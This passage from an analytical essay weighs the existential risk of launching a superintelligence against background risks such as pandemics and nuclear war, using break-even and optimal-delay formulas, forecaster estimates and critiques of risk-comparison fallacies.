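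Graham and Wiener call a trade-off a "risk offset" when both risks do the same kind of harm to the same people. These cases are the easiest to judge because nobody has to weigh different harms, such as cancer and typhoid, against each other. The choice of whether and when to launch a superintelligence is close to a risk offset if one counts only existential catastrophes, which would affect everyone whatever their cause. Launching one to escape other dangers adds the risk of the launch itself, while a pause that makes the launch safer leaves people exposed to the other dangers for longer.

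A ceiling on AI risk could take account of the other risks AI reduces. American air-quality rules let a company build a factory in a polluted area if it secures cuts elsewhere that at least match the new pollution. If regulators applied Russell's limit to the net change in risk, a developer could add more risk than the limit if it showed that AI would remove more than it added. The developer would then have to show how much risk AI would remove as well as how much it would add.

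A yearly limit also works poorly for a one-off risk. At Russell's limit, a 10% risk would take about 10 million years to build up. The people alive at the launch would bear all of its risk, even though a developer might average that risk over millions of years of protected future and call it tiny. A fairer test compares humanity's chances of survival with and without the launch.

### The break-even risk

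Let b be the background risk of existential catastrophe per year, and suppose it would last for T years if nobody built superintelligence. The chance of getting through those years is

e^(−bT)

Now suppose that launching a superintelligence carries a one-off risk x, and that a successful launch removes a share f of the background risk from then on. The chance of getting through the same period becomes

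(1 − x) × e^(−(1−f)bT)

The launch improves humanity's chances if the second expression is larger than the first. Dividing both by e^(−(1−f)bT) and rearranging gives

x < 1 − e^(−fbT)

The table shows the highest acceptable x for some illustrative values.

| Background risk per year | AI removes all of it, 100 years | AI removes half of it, 100 years | AI removes all of it, 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
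| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.1% |

Hubinger's 10% is just above the limit in the top left corner. The bottom row is close to the tightest bound on natural extinction risk, so the argument works only if man-made dangers are large.

It also depends on those dangers lasting. T should cover only the years until humanity would have made itself safe in some other way. If T were unlimited, a constant background risk would make catastrophe certain, and any x below 100% would be acceptable. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines the belief that existential risk is high now but will later become low. Thorstad argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, because a species that faces the same danger every century gains little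 by surviving any one century. A superintelligence that protected people for a few decades would likewise be worth much less than one that ended the danger for good.

The formula assumes that humanity takes the risk x only once. If the first successful system doesn't stop other companies and governments from launching their own, AI becomes part of the yearly background risk. Ten launches with a 1% risk each would use up the 9.5% in the top left corner. Preventing repeated launches might require close surveillance of every laboratory in the world, and whoever controlled that surveillance could use it to impose a permanent tyranny, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

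### How long humanity should wait

A launch may be better than never launching and still come too early. Let p(t) be the chance that a launch t years from now succeeds. The chance that humanity survives until then and the launch succeeds is

e^(−bt) × p(t)

Waiting improves this as long as p grows proportionally faster than b, or p′(t)/p(t) > b. If the risk of the launch falls at a steady rate r, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk is

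x = b / (b + r)

Suppose the risk of the launch starts at 10% and halves every five years, which makes r about 0.139. Humanity should then wait about 19 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year, by which time the launch risk is 0.7%, and about 69 years if the background risk is one in a million a year. These figures are only illustrations, because the rate of safety progress is invented.

In the first case, the background risk comes to 1.9% during the wait, and the total risk is 2.6%. Launching immediately, at a 10% risk, would be almost four times as dangerous, even though that risk nearly breaks even with never launching. The break-even formula therefore allows developers too much risk whenever a delay is possible. If the launch risk is 10% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, a one-year delay lowers the total risk if it cuts the launch risk by more than about 0.09 percentage points.

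*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 student report, makes a similar comparison. It assumes a 50% existential risk if superintelligence arrived immediately and guesses that research would lower this by one percentage point a year. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and other dangers that build up over time add only about 0.003% a year, so each year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. A reviewer doubted that progress would be this steady, because going from 2% to 1% is probably harder than going from 50% to 49%. Slower progress later would weaken the case for waiting centuries, but not the case for waiting while safety research still lowers the risk substantially.

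Delay might also make AI more dangerous. As chips become cheaper, more groups can afford to build a superintelligence, and some of them may have no safety team, according to the report. Governments may also wait less time than the formula recommends because they care about their own survival. In the example above, a government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would wait only about three years and launch the AI at a risk of 6.7%.

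### Estimates of the other risks

The best-known estimates of b come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at one in six. Ord puts the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten and by engineered pandemics at one in 30. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* highlights his less familiar estimates of one in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and one in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopia.

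If the risks are independent, those other than AI combine to about 8.7% over the century, or 0.09% a year. Ord's figures support a background risk close to the top row of the table, but almost 60% of that risk comes from the unforeseen dangers and the mixed group. Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

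Most of this risk would come from technologies that do not exist yet, so it isn't spread evenly over the century. Delaying superintelligence adds little risk until one of those technologies arrives, but might add a great deal afterwards. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers the strongest argument for speed to be that superintelligence could help people through the later dangers if it came first. If it came last, people would have to survive all the other dangers without its help, and then survive its launch. But hurrying leaves less time to make the launch safe. The paper prefers to slow work on the other dangerous technologies so that superintelligence arrives before them.

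Forecasters mostly give lower figures than Ord. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in its 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that.

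| Source | Outcome and period | All causes except AI | AI | Background risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 8.7% | 10% | 0.09% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | about 3% | 3% | 0.04% |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 2% | about 3% | 0.03% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | about 0.6% | 0.38% | 0.008% |

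The tournament's non-AI figures are rough, because subtracting one median from another does not always give the median of the difference. Superforecasters assigned 0.074% to nuclear war and 0.01% to engineered pathogens, which leaves most of their 0.6% non-AI figure unexplained.

The estimates differ greatly between rows, but within each row the AI risk and the other risks are of the same order of magnitude. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens. It would therefore be misleading to conclude that launching is safe by comparing a superforecaster's low estimate of AI risk with Ord's high estimate of background risk.

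The AI column also understates the risk of a launch, since its figures include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in the period they cover. Ord explained in a 2020 interview that his 10% combines a 50% chance that AI surpasses humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. With x at 20% and Ord's background risk of 0.09% a year, a launch would break even only if the other dangers would otherwise last about 245 years. With Hubinger's 10% and the superforecasters' background risk, those dangers would have to last about 1,300 years.

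### Reasons to think the estimates are too high

All these numbers may be far too high. A philosopher who reviewed *The Precipice* suggests that treating the evidence more sceptically might lower Ord's total from one in six to one in 1,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that it is unclear how plausibly nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could cause extinction, and they say Ord's figures contain some guesswork. They also cite critics who think his estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high, and Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assess the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen as "extremely low".

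Killing everyone with a disease is very hard. To leave only 7,000 survivors out of eight billion people, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the population. Epidemics after the European conquest killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, according to a study that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, yet many communities survived. An extinction-level pathogen would have to be biologically possible, someone would have to make it and release it, and both public health measures and medicine would have to fail everywhere. If each of these five conditions had a one in ten chance of being met, the chance of all five being met would be one in 100,000.

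Multiplying such guesses can make a risk look too small, because the steps are not independent. A group skilled enough to make such a pathogen might also design it to defeat vaccines. Some biological dangers are also unlike epidemics. In 2024, scientists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. These bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, so people who survived infection could still lose their food supply. Ord's estimate also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, even if it doesn't kill everyone.

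The way researchers choose threats can bias their risk estimates upwards. When someone makes rough estimates for a hundred unlikely threats, those ranked highest tend to be the ones they overestimated. This bias affects estimates for both engineered pandemics and AI, so it doesn't show which risk is larger. But it is a reason to be cautious about any argument that depends on the two highest-ranked threats from a long list.

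Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the tournament's organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, but nobody had tested this. The experts who stayed in the tournament may also have been unusually worried, since roughly half of those who signed up dropped out and about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about existential risk.

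### Protection and new dangers

Even if the background risk is high, f may be low. The reviewer of *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* objected that the report simply assumed a well-behaved superintelligence would reduce all other risks to zero. Its author replied that such a system would be safe by definition and powerful enough to greatly reduce every other risk, but this reply doesn't explain how. The system might design a vaccine against a plague within days, but to prevent a nuclear war it would have to persuade rival governments to trust it or take away their weapons. Another reader warned that a government whose interests conflicted with the system's might go to war against it, perhaps even before it was launched.

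How much AI could reduce other risks therefore depends partly on which of them are largest. Ord considers engineered pandemics more than 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, but *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both experts and superforecasters in the tournament thought biological threats less likely to cause extinction than nuclear war. If Ord is right, AI could reduce risk a lot through better medicine. If the forecasters are right, more depends on politics, where the benefits of intelligence are less certain.

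AI that falls short of superintelligence can make some of the same dangers worse. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord warns that language models could help more people learn to make and release dangerous pathogens. A later memo by the Forecasting Research Institute reports a survey of 46 specialists in biosecurity and laboratory biology, who estimated the yearly chance that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as outperforming virologists at solving laboratory problems. They expected strict screening of DNA orders and safeguards on AI models to lower the risk to about 0.4%.

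An epidemic of that size would fall far short of extinction, so the fivefold increase may not apply to existential risk. But AI could still increase existential risk for years before a superintelligence exists to reduce it. If AI development raises the background risk from 0.1% to 0.5% a year for ten years, and a superintelligence then removes it, the acceptable risk of the launch, measured over a century, falls from 9.5% to 4.9%. If AI raised the background risk permanently, f would be negative and no launch risk would be acceptable on these grounds.

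ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins add that AI could make weapons more powerful or help a military crisis escalate. They also cite Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who argue that continued economic growth is likely to make societies richer and more willing to pay for safety. If ordinary growth would lower the background risk anyway, there is less risk for superintelligence to remove, but if AI makes societies rich, some of the resulting safety counts as a benefit of AI.

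Graham and Wiener recommend looking for "risk-superior" options, which reduce the original risk without creating a new one. Ord describes several for pandemics. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in waste water to find a new pathogen before anyone feels ill, and schools and offices can clean their air with filters or germ-killing ultraviolet light. These methods work against both natural and engineered diseases, and none requires superintelligence. The b in the break-even formula should therefore exclude any risk that governments have removed by such steps, or could have removed at reasonable cost, because a government that has neglected them can't credibly call superintelligence the only protection against plagues.

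### Evidence that could settle the question

Smaller disasters are an uncertain guide to b. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe current technology rather than the future systems people fear. The same problem applies to pathogens that nobody can make yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts of AI extinction therefore also weakens the case for superintelligence as protection, because that case also needs forecasts of the other dangers.

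The tournament included questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050 so that its organisers could check whose forecasts were more accurate. But the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions, so the outcomes may not show which group is right about extinction.

Researchers can learn more about f through controlled trials that test how much an AI model helps untrained people carry out laboratory tasks relevant to weapons, and how much it helps specialists detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine. If defenders consistently gained more, and turned that advantage into working vaccines and sensors, the view that AI offers protection would be more convincing. Researchers would still learn little from such trials about whether a superintelligence could prevent a nuclear war.

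Progress in safety may be the easiest input to check, because researchers can see whether each new generation of models is easier or harder to control than the last. The case for an early launch also depends most on this input, because even a small yearly improvement outweighs the background risk Ord estimates. A developer who wants to launch sooner to protect humanity has to show that the other dangers are much greater than Ord believes, that they are about to increase sharply, or that another year of work would make the launch hardly any safer.

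## Whether accepting one catastrophic risk justifies another

A developer who cannot show that superintelligence would lower humanity's total risk may fall back on a simpler argument. Governments keep nuclear weapons, have paid for experiments on dangerous viruses and let the planet warm, so the world already tolerates some chance of catastrophe. If AI is no more dangerous than these, refusing it looks inconsistent. With a tolerated danger as X and AI as Y, the argument has three steps:

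1. People accept risk X.
2. Risk Y is smaller than risk X.
3. Therefore people should accept risk Y.

### The sheer size fallacy

Hansson (2004) uses the name "sheer size fallacy" for the argument that a risk should be accepted because it is smaller than one people already accept, and puts it first in a list of ten errors common in public debates about risk. In his examples, someone defends a chemical by saying that lightning is more dangerous, or a technology by saying that a falling meteorite is. The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because people accept or refuse a risk for many reasons besides its size.

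People put up with lightning because they can't abolish it, and they choose other dangers, such as driving, because they value what comes with them. Hansson argues that, strictly speaking, people accept a package that contains the risk, its benefits and anything else that affects the decision. A new risk can therefore be smaller than an accepted one and still belong to a worse package. Banning a pesticide wouldn't change the risk from lightning, so an official deciding whether to allow it should compare it with other pesticides, or with ways of farming that need none.

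In an everyday version of this argument, commentators sometimes point out after a terrorist attack that Americans are more likely to die by slipping in the tub. The journalist Justin Fox calls this comparison "The Bathtub Fallacy", according to Lawfare. If only the size of a risk mattered, the police could ignore any plot likely to kill fewer people than baths do. But people find baths useful and choose whether to take them. Tolerating one plot may also encourage others, which isn't true of falls in the bath.

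In BloombergQuint's *Stop Telling Me How Dangerous My Bathtub Is*, the writer lives in New York, a likely terrorist target, and thinks about what immigrants and visitors add to the city. The writer is accepting a package in Hansson's sense, but admits to making no rational calculation and mostly pushing the danger out of mind.

Hansson's "converse sheer size fallacy" is the reverse mistake of concluding that people should reject Y because they reject X and Y is larger. Critics of AI come close to it when they argue that nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. A larger risk can be worth taking if it brings larger benefits or is harder to avoid, which is why some patients agree to operations far more dangerous than any flight. Russell's step from reactor meltdowns to extinction has the same form, and to make it valid he needs to add the premise that AI's benefits are not large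 enough to make up for the greater danger. That premise may well be defensible, but Bostrom and others deny it.

The list also includes a "fallacy of naturalness", the mistake of deciding whether a hazard is acceptable solely by whether it is natural. Hansson, in *Radiation protection*, criticised a related argument by Wade Allison, who cited the background radiation everyone already receives in arguing that people should accept drastically higher doses. A dose far below the natural one can still do harm if enough people receive it. In 1992, the permitted yearly release of krypton-85 gas from the Sellafield nuclear plant in England would have given the average person in the world a dose about 100,000 times smaller than the natural one. If harm is proportional to dose, which some scientists dispute at such low levels, that release could have caused about six fatal cancers.

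Calling an argument a fallacy rarely ends a dispute. In *Fallacies of risk*, the climate scientist Judith Curry applied Hansson's list to climate policy and found that each side could use it against the other. Opponents of urgent action could accuse its supporters of the sheer size fallacy. Supporters could accuse opponents of the "delay fallacy", the belief that a decision should wait because more will be known later. In the AI dispute, a defender who cites nuclear weapons and a critic who cites aircraft limits must both still explain why the package they cite is like AI's.

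### The argument of dominant risk

Kent examines the "argument of dominant risk", his name for a version of the inference that applies to extinction. In its loosest form, a new man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the extinction risks people already face, including man-made ones such as nuclear war. A narrower form allows comparison only with natural risks that nobody can currently avoid. Some people make either form stricter by requiring the new risk to be very small compared with the existing ones. The asteroid test applies the narrower form.

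The argument is attractive because a small added risk hardly changes humanity's prospects. On Ord's estimates, the chance of getting through the next century without an existential catastrophe from any cause except AI is about 91.3%. An extra risk of one in a million a year would lower it to 91.29%. With limited time and money to spend on safety, it makes sense to start with the larger dangers. Kent also records the view that a species, like a person, may live better if it doesn't fret over tiny risks, since most people enjoy some dangerous pleasures. He grants that this is arguable, but answers that policy counts lives because people seem to share that value more widely and hold it more strongly than most others, and that there is no consensus on another basis for judging extinction risks.

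Kent answers the argument of dominant risk by pointing out that everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years, and would die of natural causes even if they faced no other danger. He then imagines an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never chose the risk. It would get little sympathy for pleading that so many people die naturally that nobody would notice the difference. About 62 million people die each year, so the industry would add only roughly one death to every 6,200, but that would not excuse it. The extra one-in-a-million risk of extinction in the previous paragraph is similar, since it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

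A defender of the argument of dominant risk can answer that societies tolerate industries with higher death tolls. Cars kill more than 36,000 people a year in the United States alone. But car makers justify their product by its usefulness, not by the number of people who die of old age. The argument of dominant risk leaves usefulness out, so their justification doesn't support it.

Kent's impression from discussions is that many thoughtful people find some version of the argument reasonable, while others, equally thoughtful, find it entirely irrational. He sides with the second group but says his short reply is not meant to dismiss the argument out of hand. His firmest conclusion is that nobody can legitimately rely on such a test to justify a risk of catastrophe unless it becomes clear that the test comes close to a consensus view, and AI developers have no such consensus.

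Someone who accepts the argument still has to check whether the risk from AI is low enough. At Hubinger's estimate of 1.05% a year, AI fails every version of the test, because the risk is about 12 times Ord's figure for all other existential risks combined. The median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is below the roughly 0.6% for all other causes combined but about five times the 0.074% for nuclear war. On those estimates, AI passes the loosest version of the test when compared with all the other risks combined, but fails when compared with nuclear war alone.

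Ordinary safety policy has the same problem. Hansson notes that officials may give protecting workers from radiation one priority when they group it with other radiation issues and another when they group it with other workplace dangers.

### Risks that people accept separately

A rule that looks at one risk at a time also has no way of limiting the total. If each of n independent risks has a probability p, the chance that at least one of them happens is

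1 − (1 − p)^n

Ten independent 3% risks of catastrophe create about a 26% chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and 23 of them create a chance slightly above 50%. Each risk can look small to the people who decide to accept it, but everyone else is exposed to all of them.

The versions of the argument of dominant risk differ greatly here. The table is based on a scenario in which natural hazards are the only extinction risk at the start, and ten new technologies then arrive one after another, each using its full allowance. "Very small" means one hundredth in the table.

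| Allowance for each new technology | Total risk after ten technologies |
|---|---|
| Equal to all existing risks combined | 1,024 times the natural risk |
| Equal to the natural risk | 11 times the natural risk |
| A hundredth of all existing risks combined | 10.5% above the natural risk |
| A hundredth of the natural risk | 10% above the natural risk |

The loosest rule allows each new risk to be as large as the existing total, so every risk that people accept raises the allowance for the next one, and the total can double each time. If the natural extinction risk were 1 in 870,000 a year, ten technologies could raise the total to about 1 in 850 a year. A defender can reasonably answer this objection by adopting a stricter rule. If each new risk were limited to a hundredth of the existing total, it would take 70 technologies to double the total.

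The online essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that no rule of this kind is strict enough. If people can always be persuaded to take one more extinction risk in return for some benefit, they will eventually be unlucky. They could promise to stop after the next risk, but they will be just as tempted to make the same promise next time, so the essay concludes that they must start refusing now. It compares humanity to someone who plays Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, that player's chance of surviving to collect all the money is about one in 80 million.

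The conclusion is too strong, because the total risk approaches certainty only if the individual risks don't shrink fast enough. If the first is 3% and each later one is half as large as the one before, the total never reaches 6%, however many there are. A society could also set a limit on its total extinction risk and stop when it reached that limit. The essay's argument about broken promises applies here too, since people would ask for an exception for each new project. That is a reason to make the limit hard to change, but it doesn't show that the limit has to be zero.

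Risks can add up without any one of them having been a mistake. At current rates, an American's lifetime risk of dying on the roads is a little under 1%, built up over thousands of trips, and each trip may still have been worth making. Drivers weigh the risk of each trip against its benefit, but a rule based only on the size of the risk leaves the benefit out.

The essay makes exceptions for an AI that lowers the total risk of extinction and for a risk taken to avoid a fate worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny run by a rival state with the help of AI. A permanent tyranny would already count as an existential catastrophe, so both exceptions require comparing humanity's prospects with and without the launch.

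A reader commenting on the essay objected that a developer doesn't see superintelligence as one more round of roulette, because success might bring lasting safety. A 3% launch risk would then be the last in the series instead of one of ten. The reader still wanted governments to work towards a global pause, because extinction from any other cause seemed very unlikely for many decades.

### What past tolerance is evidence of

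The argument that accepting one catastrophic risk justifies accepting another also assumes that people do accept the first. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues criticised this assumption in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), a book on how societies decide what is safe enough. They argued that people choose between options, not risks, so a danger that is acceptable when nothing better is available may be unacceptable once something better appears. Treating past behaviour as approval assumes that people knew about the danger, had a real choice and chose well.

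Leaded petrol fails on all three counts. Motorists used it for most of the twentieth century, but few knew how badly the lead harmed children, and for many years those who did often couldn't buy anything else. Governments eventually decided that allowing it had been a mistake, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Nobody now argues that the world's long tolerance of lead justifies accepting a new pollutant that is half as harmful.

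The catastrophic risks used as benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Secrecy hid much of the nuclear danger from the public, officials resumed the pathogen experiments without a vote, and no country can stop global warming on its own.

A defender of revealed preference can fairly object that nobody chooses with perfect information or unlimited options. If acceptance required both, no behaviour would count as evidence of it. But some behaviour is much better evidence than the rest. A motorcyclist who knows the accident figures and could afford a car has plainly accepted the risk of riding, whereas a child who breathed lead from passing traffic had not accepted the risk of lead exposure.

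Suppose, though, that a society did knowingly accept a 1% risk and then refused an otherwise similar 0.5% risk. That would be inconsistent, but the society could correct this by either rejecting both risks or accepting both. Someone who already thinks the nuclear danger is a scandal would take the comparison as another reason to disarm. The three-step argument gives no reason to prefer one correction to the other.

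A society may also have good grounds for tolerating an old risk while refusing a new one, because giving up something already in use is often harder than never adopting it. British law still lets people drive 1950s cars without seat belts, but manufacturers may not sell new cars without them. This argument gives AI's critics only limited help, because refusing a new technology can also mean losing a lot. Kent could describe a collider's risk as easily avoidable because the world would lose only some physics experiments. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases would say that refusing it means giving up an enormous benefit, even though nobody depends on it yet.

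### The case for consistent treatment

The number of lives saved is a strong argument for judging all risks alike. Suppose a government has £100 million for safety. One programme saves a life for every £1 million and another for every £10 million. If officials divide the money equally, they save 55 people. If they spend it all on the cheaper programme, they save 100. Under the equal split, 45 more people die because the government pays ten times as much to prevent some deaths as others.

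In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) describes the ideal behind this reasoning, in which analysts would measure risks the same way in every part of society, from breast screening to railways, and money would go wherever it reduced the total most. He calls this the "technocratic dream" and rejects it because safety decisions are tied to other decisions, as road safety is to town planning and workplace safety is to labour law. A single calculation for everything would override the procedures by which people in each field settle such questions, which Hansson considers incompatible with democracy as we know it. This is a good reason not to let a formula decide everything. But the 45 people still died, and a government that values some lives at a tenth of others should be able to explain why.

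The argument from lives saved is about where to spend money on reducing risks, so it does little to justify adding one. It also depends on how cheaply each risk can be reduced. If arms control could cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million for $1 billion, and AI safety work could do the same for $100 million, the money should go to AI safety first, even if nuclear war were the greater danger.

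Refusing all comparisons would also cause problems. Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, which can be overridden, but normally only in the person's own interest. He acknowledges that the right can't be absolute, because one resident could then ban every car in town. He also finds no basis in theories of rights for choosing a probability below which the right would no longer apply. Requiring everyone's actual consent wouldn't work either, because neighbours would veto each other's coal fires and cars until nobody could do anything. Officials therefore have to set a limit, and if they may not consider the limits others have set, their choice is likely to be arbitrary.

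Kent has a low opinion of the argument of dominant risk, but he calls comparisons "indispensable" for exposing inconsistencies in policy. He bases his own limit for collider risk on a comparison with British rules for nuclear waste. This looks rather like the converse sheer size fallacy, but both risks are man-made and imposed on the public, and Kent allows that benefits could justify a looser limit.

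The comparison requires the physicists to explain why their experiment deserves a different standard. An AI executive who would never let an airline run a 10% risk of killing its passengers must explain the same about AI. The executive may have a good answer, such as the lives AI could save, but that would be a claim about benefits, which others could examine.

### When a comparison carries weight

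Comparing two risks is most useful when they are alternatives. If a town must get its electricity from either a coal plant or a reactor, the reactor's lower risk is a reason to choose it, whether or not anyone ever approved of the coal plant. AI developers are not offering to replace nuclear weapons or dangerous virus research, so if people accept AI because they already tolerate those dangers, they will be adding a third risk to the other two.

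The risks should also fall on the same people. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of being killed, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Even though these are alternatives in a single decision, Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one person. This condition is easier to meet for extinction, which would kill everyone whatever its cause, although different people may profit from each risk.

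A third requirement is that the risks come with similar benefits. A cancer patient who accepts the dangers of chemotherapy need not accept a hair dye that is a hundredth as dangerous. This condition may favour AI developers. If AI would do far more good than pathogen research ever has, people who knowingly accepted the risk from that research could consistently accept a larger one from AI.

Finally, people must have accepted the first risk knowingly, with some power to refuse it. Otherwise the risk exists but has not been accepted. Expert approval is not a substitute. Hansson's list includes a "technocratic fallacy", the belief that scientists should decide whether a risk is acceptable because they are the right people to measure it. Knowing how often a valve fails gives an engineer no special authority to decide how many deaths a town should tolerate.

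Few comparisons meet all four conditions, but one that meets most of them can still be informative. If a comparison fails only because the two risks are not alternatives, someone who accepted the first has a reason to consider the second. But accepting the second would mean bearing both, and the combined risk may be more than they are willing to take. For example, a worker who takes a dangerous job for the pay can reasonably turn down a second one that is slightly safer.

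By these conditions, the best benchmark for launching a superintelligence now is launching one several years later, after more safety work. The two are alternatives, they endanger mostly the same people, and they offer similar benefits, except that people who die during the wait would miss them. The comparison can therefore help people decide when to launch, but it can't show that they should launch at all, because no public has knowingly accepted either risk.
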